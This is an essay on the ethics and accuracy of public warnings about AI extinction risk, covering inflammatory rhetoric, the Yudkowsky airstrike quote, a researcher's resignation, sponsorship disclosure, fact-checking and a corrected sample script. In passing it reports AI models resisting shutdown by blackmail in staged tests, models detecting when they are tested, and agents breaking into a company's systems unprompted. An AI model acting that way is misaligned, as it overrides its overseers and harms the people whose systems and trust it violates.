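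"The people building superintelligence are mass murderers" goes too far, and it is also false. Murder means an intentional killing that has already happened, but nobody has built a superintelligence, and most developers say they are trying to prevent a disaster. The word could also lead people to conclude that force against developers is justified, even if the speaker never encourages it, because most people think it is right to use force against somebody who is committing mass murder.

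The hardest of the three is "AI bosses are gambling with our children's lives, and somebody has to stop them." It contains none of the words on Mowshowitz's list. "Gambling" is a fair description of taking a risk one knows about, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign the 2023 statement on extinction. The second half is the problem, because it doesn't say who should stop them or how. A better version would be:

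> The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They are still building more powerful systems, and I think that is reckless. Please ask your representative to support a law that would stop them.

This still blames particular people for something they did, gives readers evidence to judge the charge, and asks for one lawful action. Writers can avoid the word "murderer" and still criticize executives' decisions bluntly.

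Mowshowitz thinks speakers may call a model such as Claude Mythos a "weapon of mass destruction" if they believe it, though he says he is open to argument about particular phrases. This phrase is more doubtful because "weapon" suggests that Anthropic built the model to kill people, which it didn't. Saying that criminals could use it to attack power grids would be clearer and less inflammatory.

The same limits should apply to people who attack the warnings. Mowshowitz reports that an investor called for violence against Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and that some supporters of faster development call anyone who delays AI a murderer. That accusation also depends on a forecast, and a disturbed reader could act on it just as easily.

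### Asking for force by law

Every call for a binding law is a call for some force, because governments eventually arrest people who refuse to obey. Critics sometimes conclude that demanding an AI ban is no different from demanding violence. Yudkowsky replies that people can learn what a law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it, whereas nobody can predict or avoid a stranger with a firebomb. He admits that laws can be unjust and that governments don't always follow their own rules. So the distinction justifies asking for a law, but someone still has to show that the law is good.

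His article for TIME in March 2023 shows how easily readers can miss the distinction. He proposed an international ban on the largest AI training runs and said governments had to enforce it even against countries that hadn't signed. In the best-known phrase, he told them to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics soon claimed he had called for "bombing datacenters", and some said "nuking" them.

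He wrote neither phrase, so putting either in quotation marks is a fabrication. As a paraphrase, "bombing data centres" is partly right, since airstrikes drop bombs or fire missiles. But it leaves out that governments would carry out the strikes, and only to enforce an international agreement. Without those facts, a reader may picture a terrorist attack.

"Nuking" is wrong about the weapon, though the word has some basis. In the article, Yudkowsky said that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Earlier, in off-the-cuff remarks, he had also imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce a ban with nuclear weapons. He has since withdrawn that example and apologised for it. Critics can object, without misquoting him, that an airstrike on a nuclear-armed country might start a war that kills millions.

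Yudkowsky thinks the original phrase was clear even out of context. It could have been clearer. It is an instruction that doesn't say whom it is instructing, and the treaty, the warnings and the type of weapon are all missing from it. He says that TIME gave him one day to write the article, which may explain some of this. People were always going to quote the most alarming phrase on its own, so that phrase had to contain its own limits:

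> If a country breaks the ban and ignores repeated warnings, the governments that signed the treaty should be willing to destroy its data centre with a conventional airstrike, even though this could start a war.

A dishonest critic could still quote only part of this sentence, but would have to leave out the governments, the treaty and the warnings to make it sound like a call for terrorism.

Leaving out the use of force altogether would also mislead people. Yudkowsky says he mentioned airstrikes because a treaty that nobody enforces wouldn't stop anyone, and because countries need to know in advance what would provoke an attack. Voters need to know too, because somebody who signs a petition for a worldwide ban may be picturing inspectors and fines, and might not sign if they knew its authors were prepared to risk a war.

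## Choosing speakers and disclosing interests

Before backing a ban, voters may also want to know who is asking for it and what that person stands to gain. Critics raised both questions about Jacob Coxon as soon as he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026.

### The resignation thread

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. In his thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself.

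Coxon also explains in the thread why he thought they were doing it. In the Turkish version printed in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he says that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the risks to heart. People at Anthropic understood the risks, but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon thought a private company should not start such a gamble. He was hopeful that American companies could agree on a pace, but less hopeful about preventing a global race, which might take something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

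Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's thread had more than 150 million views within two days. She criticised him for offering no proof and for not saying what anyone should do. She is right about the proof, since he published no documents and described no misconduct that wasn't already public. But he did propose an agreed pace and a temporary ban, though he gave no details. Her headline also attributes the forecast to Coxon, but he wrote that "the people building AI" believed it. He evidently shares their fear, but his job gave him direct knowledge only of what they believed.

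### Claims about Coxon

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The article also reports that he still owned shares in OpenAI. Anyone who says that Coxon gave up his equity should add that he kept his OpenAI shares.

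Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) says Coxon spent less than two months at Anthropic. It relies on a commentator who dated a photograph of him at a research conference to July 8, which is weak evidence of when he started a job. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, writes "about six weeks" "or at most a few months". Until somebody produces an employment record, a careful writer can say "four months, by his own account". A shorter stay would weaken his claims about Anthropic, but not those about OpenAI, where he spent most of the three years.

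Townhall also suspects that somebody organised the resignation. Three well-known advocates of AI regulation reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety work and has invested in Anthropic. Coxon answered "Not at all" when the television host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties.

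Coxon clearly planned the announcement, since he had arranged an interview with the Wall Street Journal. But planning an announcement doesn't require a sponsor, and campaigners would repost a message like this whether or not they knew it was coming. A profile of Coxon should mention the scholarship he received four years earlier, though it doesn't show that anyone directed him. The newsletter Obsolete rejects the theory that the message was planted because no fake grassroots campaign could, it argues, get 100 million views in a day. This argument is also weak, since a planted message can spread widely if the public is ready for it.

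The accusations also conflict with each other. Townhall quotes a claim that the post was part of an operation to "regulate AI into oblivion", and then calls such warnings a "genius marketing tactic" for AI companies. Regulation that severe would be disastrous for the companies the marketing is supposed to help.

### What an insider can know

Coxon's thread and interviews make several kinds of claim, and his experience supports some of them much better than others.

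| Claim | What his experience adds | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI fear it could kill everyone | A lot, because he heard them say so | An anonymous survey of staff |
| The companies are behaving irresponsibly | Something, but he gave few details | Documents, audits, accounts from other staff |
| Models know when they are in a test | A lot, because he calls it "a daily fact" of the work | Published experiments |
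| Extinction is likely | Very little | Arguments and evidence that outsiders can check |

The claim about colleagues has the best support, because Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both confirmed it under their own names while still working at Anthropic, and Hubinger's reply included his own estimate of the danger. The claim about conduct has less support, because Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried about what the pressure would lead it to do later. He could still consistently call the company irresponsible if he thinks that joining the race is itself irresponsible, as the thread suggests. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarizes his position well, which is that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure on it. It would be wrong for a video to introduce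 him as the man who exposed safety violations at Anthropic.

The science writer Philip Ball complains in Prospect that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants "many different kinds of expertise". Whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on biology, computer security and how governments behave, and training language models doesn't make anyone an expert on those. Insiders do have the advantage of seeing powerful models before the public does, which makes them better witnesses to how fast AI is improving than to what will happen if it keeps improving.

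A producer should choose speakers who are qualified to make their particular claims. A former employee can describe the mood inside a company, and a microbiologist can say whether an engineered virus could do what a scenario requires. Someone who argues that extinction is likely should be able to answer an informed critic. The singer Sheryl Crow, who urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, can bring a warning to people who would otherwise miss it, but her support isn't evidence that the warning is correct.

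### Are extinction warnings marketing?

Serazio makes the most careful case that warnings about AI serve as marketing, because he allows that the speakers may be sincere. AI companies need enormous investment, and OpenAI and Anthropic both want to sell shares to the public, so a reputation for unmatched power is worth a lot to them. Serazio therefore considers Coxon's warning part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Ball similarly argues that enthusiasts and alarmists both advertise how awesome the technology is.

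Coxon's thread contains a warning that could serve as advertising for AI if it didn't mention hacking. Just before the part about killing everyone, he said that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and transform any field overnight.

The newsletter Big Technology replies that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". Politicians responded to them by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, endorsed a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggested that Congress should act next. (Newport's title is unfair, since Anthropic's staff had described a fear and threatened nobody.)

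On November 12, 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law, asking a judge to stop them from developing new models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the complaint cites statements by executives Dario Amodei and Elon Musk that AI could destroy civilisation. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the complaint also cites documented cyberattacks by AI systems.

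All this evidence makes it hard to believe that the companies planned Coxon's warning as an advertisement. It is weaker evidence about whether executives' statements in earlier years were advertising, because an advertisement can backfire, and nobody in 2023 knew that a court might read those statements in 2026. Coxon's loss of his shares is good evidence of his sincerity but not of Amodei's.

Anthropic's filing for its public share offering addresses investors directly, but it doesn't settle whether the company uses talk of extinction to attract them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". However, companies commonly list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the filing mentions existential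 risk only briefly and plays the danger down. This is some evidence against the view that extinction is the company's best pitch to investors, though lawyers may have shaped the wording more than salespeople did.

### Motive and effect

A sincere warning about AI can still make AI companies richer. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus accepts that most people who warned about AI meant well. But he argues that their announcements that human-level AI was close gave the companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation, which sped up the race they wanted to slow.

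Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, which fits this account. But Marcus doesn't try to estimate how much money the companies would have raised without the warnings, and ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users must have impressed investors too. Part of his complaint is that the warnings oversold what AI could do. He quotes an essay he drafted in summer 2025, in which he was "hard-pressed" to find any area where language models truly acted on their own. But a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

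Marcus's argument is useful to writers even if he exaggerates the effect, because they can often choose wording that sounds less like an advertisement. For example, "Its makers don't know how to control the systems they are trying to build" gives a warning without the praise in "This is the most powerful technology in history." Hubinger said much the same when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

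### Who pays

Campaign groups pay creators because creators have the audience. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had a total of just over 8,000 views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

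Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told the newspaper in a statement that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The article doesn't say how the episode was labelled. Viewers needed to know that ControlAI paid for it, and Green's own opinion would also have been useful to them.

Other money comes with looser conditions. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme, and its public application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output in that time to be about AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as extinction. One creator publicly asked for money on the funding site Manifund, in a proposal whose stated aim was to confront people with the extinction threat more often each day.

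The AI industry's allies also pay influencers. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video on behalf of Build American AI, a non-profit. The videos were to present China's progress in AI as a threat, and according to a passage quoted in Obsolete, the goal was to "subtly shift public debate". Lorenz found out because the agency offered her money. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* calls the campaign secret.

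Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the super PAC $25 million. OpenAI says he gave the money personally and that the company has funded neither group, but the head of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text to a reporter. A writer can state Brockman's donation as fact and should report that there is a dispute over whether OpenAI itself provided funding.

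Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, also connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second account posted an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, a group on the industry's side was impersonating its opponents, which is much worse than failing to label a video as an ad.

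Speakers without a sponsor can still have interests. Anthropic employees' shares vest after six months, so most long-serving staff who comment on AI risk probably have a lot of money at stake. Big Technology points out that people who denounce AI companies can gain book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups. Creators also earn money and status from views. Drew Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views.

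An interest can also lead a speaker to soften a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

### What the advertising rules require

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, people who promote a product should clearly disclose any payment or other connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect. The guides cover goods and services, so they mostly don't apply to a video advocating a ban on superintelligence. Federal election rules require "paid for by" notices on many political advertisements, but they generally don't require influencers to disclose that a political group paid for a post.

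The British advertising code requires advertisements to be obviously identifiable as advertisements. The regulator applies this rule to an influencer's post if a sponsor paid for it and had some control over the content. The code exempts advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election or referendum.

Since October 2025, the European Union's regulation on political advertising has covered paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections. Each message needs a label that names the sponsor and leads to more detail, including the amount paid. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and then shows viewers a brief notice, but the notice doesn't say who paid.

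An American group could therefore pay for a video about AI and hide the payment, quite possibly without breaking any law. Hiding the payment would still fail the disclosure test, because most viewers would mind finding out about it later.

### How much an interest should count

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in making it. Suppose that an employee with nothing to gain would say "my colleagues are frightened" 60% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought the claim 50% likely should move to about 92% after hearing it. A paid speaker might say it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't, which should move the same listener only to 60%. The paid speaker's statement is much weaker evidence, but it still slightly supports the claim.

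An argument that readers can check doesn't depend on the speaker's word in this way. If Coxon had secretly worked for a lobbying firm, his account of private conversations would be nearly worthless, but the reasons for thinking that a superintelligence would be hard to control would be just as strong or weak. The same goes for an AI company's claim that its product is safe, if the company publishes the tests. Critics who object to a speaker's funding have a reason to check the argument, but they still have to check it.

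An editor checking a paid speaker's script should look first for what it leaves out. Few sponsors ask for outright lies, but many would rather not hear the best objection to their policy.

### A disclosure for a sponsored video

Viewers need to know who paid, what the sponsor wants, who controlled the script and whether the presenter agrees with it. The presenter should say this aloud near the start, with the sponsor's name on screen throughout in case somebody reposts a clip. If there is room for only one sentence, it should name the sponsor and its aim. "Sponsored by the Harbour Campaign" tells viewers very little if they have never heard of the group. For that imaginary sponsor, a full version might be:

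> The Harbour Campaign paid us $20,000 to make this video. It wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It suggested the subject and checked the script for mistakes, but we wrote it and had the final say. I'm less sure than the campaign is that AI could kill everyone, and I'll tell you where I disagree with it. I don't own shares in any AI company, and we don't get paid more if you sign the campaign's petition.

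## Reviewing and correcting a finished piece

A video can fully disclose its funding and still get its facts wrong. In 2007 the High Court in England considered Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*, a warning that was mostly right but contained several mistakes. The British government had sent the film to state secondary schools. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor and father of two, asked the court to declare this unlawful, because schools must not promote one-sided political views and must present political issues in a balanced way.

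### A sound film with nine errors

Burton (2007), the judge in *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*, accepted that Gore's account of the causes and likely effects of climate change was "broadly accurate", but identified nine "errors". He put the word in quotation marks because his job was to apply education law, not to settle scientific questions. The table shows five of the errors.

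| What the film claimed or implied | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Melting ice could soon raise the sea by up to 20 feet | A rise that large would take millennia |
| Pacific islanders had already had to evacuate to New Zealand | There was no evidence of any such evacuation |
| A study had found polar bears that drowned while swimming up to 60 miles to find ice | The only study either side could find described four bears that drowned because of a storm |
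| Global warming was melting the snows of Kilimanjaro | Scientists couldn't establish that human-caused warming was the main reason |
| Global warming caused the devastation of Hurricane Katrina | There wasn't enough evidence to show this |

The passage on sea level misled people even though none of its sentences were false. Gore described what would happen "if" the ice melted but didn't say how long that would take. The Kilimanjaro claim had already impressed the Environment Secretary, who mentioned the mountain in the press release announcing that schools would get the film.

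Burton let schools keep showing the film after the government agreed to correct its guidance for teachers. The new note on sea level explained that such a rise would take millennia, then added that even small rises could have very serious effects, with many millions more people flooded each year by the 2080s. This is a good model for a correction because it fixes the mistake without suggesting that the danger has gone away. Burton also decided that teachers had to receive the note on paper, in the same pack as the film, and not just on a website.

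Dimmock's lawyer wanted equal time for opposing views. Burton ruled that "balanced" means only "fair and dispassionate", so a teacher can give a weak theory a brief mention.

The Times' *Al Gore’s inconvenient judgment* (2007) opened by reporting that a judge had found the film "littered with nine inconvenient untruths". A reader who saw only that sentence wouldn't guess that the judge thought the film broadly accurate. The legal blog Head of Legal criticised the judgment for micromanaging teaching, which may be right, but the problem with the polar bear study remains.

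Burton could compare the film with an IPCC report that both sides accepted as the scientific consensus. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction from AI that way. A reviewer can correct a video's claims about a study, a quotation or an incident, but can check only whether it reports Hubinger's or the superforecasters' estimate accurately, not whether the estimate is right.

### Checking the piece before release

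A review should start with a list of every factual claim in the piece. Someone other than the writer then traces each claim to the original study, speech or court document, rather than to an article about it. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes an error this can catch. A New York Times article cited a study as evidence that machine-learning systems raise students' performance, but the study doesn't mention machine learning.

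80,000 Hours' *Open Contracting Position on the Video Team* (2026) includes some of this work in the duties of a part-time writing assistant, such as "hunting down claims" and finding sources "when the script needs it". A video seen by millions of people needs a source for every claim.

The checker should go through the list again just before release, because true claims can go out of date. The animation channel Rational Animations made *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025) with ControlAI. Its script, published as *RA x ControlAI video*, claimed that the founders of "every top AI company" had spoken out about the risk of extinction. The channel's head writer, who posts as Writer, later admitted that the team had written one part before DeepSeek became a "top lab" and had forgotten to adjust it. This was probably the line about founders. Anyone who traced that line to the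 2023 statement on extinction would also have noticed that no leader of Meta had signed it.

Next, a specialist should read the piece. The same video used the universal approximation theorem to argue that a large enough AI model could do any human intellectual task. Roughly, the theorem proves that a large enough neural network can approximate any mathematical function. Commenters on LessWrong objected that much simpler methods, including a big enough lookup table, can do this too, and that the theorem doesn't show how well a trained model will handle new situations.

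A writer agreed that the criticism was broadly correct and called the line an honest mistake, though the script's main author still disagreed. The team's scripts and storyboards go through several rounds of feedback, but nobody removed the line. More rounds may not help unless a reviewer knows the subject.

An informed sceptic should also read the whole draft, mark the sentence they would attack first, and check that the piece states their objection as they would. 80,000 Hours credited two technical advisers on its third video, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and interviewed people with a range of views on the book, including a congressman and a former AI adviser to President Trump. The presenter also explains where the team disagrees with the book. That is more than most channels do, but the people interviewed may not have read the script.

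The last check before release is to show the piece to people who know little about AI and ask them to state its claim, the condition attached to it and one serious objection. One commenter on the announcement of that third video worried that it was too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on viewers, but nobody in the thread answered. Another couldn't tell why the AI in the story had released a virus, or how this stopped its competitors. Ten test viewers might have revealed the same confusion while the team could still fix it.

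The team behind the channel AI in Context tests its thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise a video. It launches each video with several and compares them for about six hours, and someone checks the results almost continuously for the first few days. This shows which picture gets more views, but a misleading picture could easily win.

### Sources and corrections

Many Rational Animations videos explain research that viewers can look up. Lifeboat Foundation's *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (2024) reproduces one video's description, which links to OpenAI's paper about the incident in the video. Source links like this are useful, but viewers have to guess which source supports which claim. A better description would list each claim with its time in the video and the page or passage that supports it, and would mark the claims that are only the maker's judgement.

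Viewers will still find mistakes, and makers should give them an easy way to report what they find. 80,000 Hours published a feedback form with its second video and acknowledged that it had left out many counterarguments. Makers should also decide in advance who will answer reports and how quickly.

Correcting a YouTube video is awkward because replacing it means uploading it again at a new address, with no views or comments. A small mistake can stay in the video if a pinned comment and the first lines of the description correct it. If a mistake would change what a viewer concludes, the creator should cut the passage or take the video down.

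Rational Animations' admission about the theorem is in a forum comment, while the video has had more than a million views. Few of those viewers will ever read the forum. A pinned comment under the video could say:

> Correction: We used the universal approximation theorem to suggest that a large enough AI could do any intellectual task humans can do. The theorem doesn't show this, because it doesn't cover what an AI will learn from training. We still think AI could reach human level, for the other reasons in the video.

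This tells people what was wrong and what remains, as the court-approved note on sea level does. Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist ends with a shorter log, which records that they "corrected the text in pitfall 7". Keeping any log is good practice, but readers who relied on the old text can't tell from this entry whether the change matters to them.

### What existing standards leave out

Journalists already have rules for much of this. The code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American group, tells reporters to use original sources where possible and to correct mistakes promptly and prominently. The Editors' Code, which most large British newspapers follow, bans headlines that the article doesn't support. That rule would cover the headline that changed the date in Hubinger's estimate to 2030, since the article itself reported the estimate correctly. The Editors' Code also lets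 newspapers campaign, provided they distinguish comment and conjecture from fact.

Neither code specifies what a forecast has to include. A newspaper could accurately quote an expert on "a 10% risk of doom", label it as opinion, and never tell readers what event the expert meant or by when. The codes also have no specific rules for describing staged experiments, and they don't bind campaign groups or independent YouTubers.

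Kapoor and Narayanan's list of pitfalls is more specific to AI. They compiled it from more than 50 articles in five publications. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit* estimates that using the list takes less than half an hour. Several pitfalls apply directly to warnings about AI, such as treating company researchers as neutral, giving numbers without their uncertainty, and leaving limitations until the end of the article.

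But Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the list in 2022 to stop journalists from overselling AI products, so it offers little help with articles that play down a danger. Their first pitfall is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they may soon do so. A journalist who followed that advice today couldn't accurately report how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the accompanying essay, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, they complain that widespread talk of extinction overshadows present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments later found no consistent sign of this effect among readers.

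Campaigners also have guides, such as the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, which recommends starting from shared values, avoiding jargon and hyperbole, admitting uncertainty and leaving people with some hope. This is sensible advice, but the guide doesn't cover how to check or correct claims. It needed checking itself, since it lists "AIs blackmailing humans" among "real incidents", although the well-known blackmail cases come from experiments with fictional victims.

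### Scoring videos by weighted minutes

None of these standards produces a score that a funder could use to compare videos. In 2025 Austin Chen of the funding site Manifund and Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants there, proposed one. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, calculate a video's "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" as

views × length in minutes × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm,

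and divide the result by what the video cost. The three weights are:

- Qa, the importance of the audience, where 1 is a random person and an audience consisting only of the US President might score a billion
- Qf, how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber
- Qm, how closely the message matches what the rater wants people to hear, from −1 to 1.

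Michaël Trazzi, who runs one of the channels they rated, disputed his scores in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a copy of the same post. As an example of viewing habits, Trazzi mentioned a 12-minute video with 40,000 views, of which people watched about 40% on average. That makes

40,000 × 12 × 0.4 = 192,000 viewer minutes.

Chen and Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, so the video would score 38,400. Trazzi thought the weight should be 6 × 0.45 × 1 = 2.7, which would give the same video with the same viewers a score of 518,400, 13.5 times as high.

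The weights are the raters' own judgements. For example, Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highly partly because everyone in an informal survey of about 50 people named him. Abramovitch had met most of them at a shared workspace and a social event in San Francisco, and he accepts that this biased the answers. He also encourages readers to use their own weights, which is the right way to use the formula, though two funders may then get opposite rankings.

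The choice of unit also affects the ranking. When another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, and the next channel had 36.

More seriously, the formula has no term for accuracy. A gripping video that presented the blackmail experiment as a real crime could get a high score from a rater who liked its message. Funders should therefore score only videos that have passed a factual review. They could also replace part of Qf with a measurement, such as the share of test viewers who can state the video's claim and its condition.

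### A script with six faults

The left-hand column of this table is an invented 120-word script for a short video. Each line has one main fault.

| Draft | Fault | Corrected line |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies are racing to build machines smarter than all of humanity put together, and when they succeed, everyone on Earth will die. | States a disputed conditional claim as a certainty | AI companies are racing to build machines smarter than all of humanity put together. Some researchers think that if anyone does this with today's methods, everyone will die. |
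| Anthropic itself says there's a ten per cent chance that this happens by the year 2030. | Misreports whose estimate it is, the number and the date | A senior researcher at Anthropic personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036 at over 10%, without saying what precautions he assumes. Other experts' guesses run from under 1% to over 90%. |
| It has already started. Last year, an AI model blackmailed an engineer who was trying to shut it down. | Presents a staged test as a real event | In a test last year that researchers built to tempt them, leading AI models usually tried to blackmail a fictional executive. This July, during hacking tests, OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems. |
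| Researchers have worked out what comes next, month by month. First the AI builds up a robot economy, then releases a biological weapon that kills almost everyone. | Presents a scenario as a forecast | Nobody knows what would happen next. In one invented story, the AI builds up a robot economy, then kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. Much of it is guesswork. |
| No serious scientist disputes any of this, and the only people who say otherwise work for the companies. | Denies that informed critics exist | Many experts disagree. They expect engineers to fix problems gradually as AI improves. Worried researchers reply that nobody can safely test the first AI able to defeat us. |
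| But you can still stop it. Sign the petition below today, and your children will be safe. | Promises something that no petition can deliver | The petition below asks for a worldwide ban on building such machines. Signing won't guarantee anyone's safety, but it tells politicians what you want. |

The corrected script has 179 words, which would add about 24 seconds at a normal speaking pace. If the video can't be longer, the maker should cut the invented story first, since it is the weakest evidence. The maker can cut the blackmail test next, because the break-in is a real event and needs less explanation. That leaves 128 words, and the maker can reach 120 by tightening sentences without dropping the condition, the date or the critics.
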